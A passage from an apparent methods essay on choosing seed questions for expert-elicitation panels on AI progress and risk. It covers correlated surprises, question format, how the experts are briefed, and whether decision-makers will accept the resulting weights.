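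The number of sources matters as much as the number of questions. In Calleo's analysis of related seeds, N questions carry as much information as N/δ independent ones. If no correlation is negative, δ for the usual three quantiles lies between

1 + 0.27κ and 1 + κ

where κ is the sum of a question's correlations with all the other questions, averaged over the set. The correlations are between surprises, meaning how far each answer lies above or below what the expert expected. For twelve questions, this gives:

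| Set of twelve questions | κ | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two from each of six sources, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair | 0.5 | 8 to 11 |
| A correlation of 0.2 between all of them | 2.2 | 4 to 8 |
| All from one source, with a correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 to 5 |

Taking two questions from each kind of fact is a good start, but the middle row may describe AI better. If the whole field moves faster than experts expect, benchmark scores, revenue and chip sales will all be surprisingly high. Cooke and Goossens describe a similar case, a panel on how airborne particles settle, in which 13 of the 14 seed answers were above the median of the equally weighted combination. An analyst can reduce the problem by including quantities that don't simply rise with progress, such as the gap between two releases or the cost of extra reasoning effort.

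Ignoring these correlations can change the weights. When Calleo recalculated 45 published studies with δ between 1.25 and 2, more than 5% of the weight moved to different experts in 29 to 44% of the studies.

Two questions of each kind are too few to show whether an expert is good at one kind and bad at another. Ten of each kind would bring the total to 60. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels for different fields if there is enough money. A cheaper option is to choose the two or three kinds of fact closest to the target and ask five or more questions about each.

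### Format and preparation

Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same format as the target questions, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. This is hard to do for AI risk, where the target is often the probability of a single event, such as a successful attack. If the analyst can reword the target as a rate, such as the number of successes in 1,000 attempts, questions about benchmark success rates have a similar format.

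Questions whose answers are small counts or extreme percentages also cause trouble. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, experts estimate how many of ten coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one reef can only give zero as her 5% quantile, which implies a 5% chance that no reefs will become diseased, when she may think the chance is much higher. A question about how many models have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP would have the same flaw, since Epoch AI's published figures include only three such models.

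Analysts often don't tell experts where the seed data come from, because people in a small field may know the measurements. But many AI questions have a single answer only if the question names the source, and then the expert knows where to look. Hanea and Nane recommend that experts who take part remotely answer questions about the past in a live session with the facilitator.

The briefing material must not contain the answers to the seed questions, but a useful briefing on AI progress would normally include METR's time horizons, recent prices and revenue figures. The analyst should therefore choose the seed questions first and then remove any figures that answer them from the briefing.

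Whoever commissioned the study should see the seed questions before the interviews. Colson and Cooke warn that decision-makers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seeds are relevant to the target. If the analyst can't find seeds they accept, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up on performance weights and choosing a more modest goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion.
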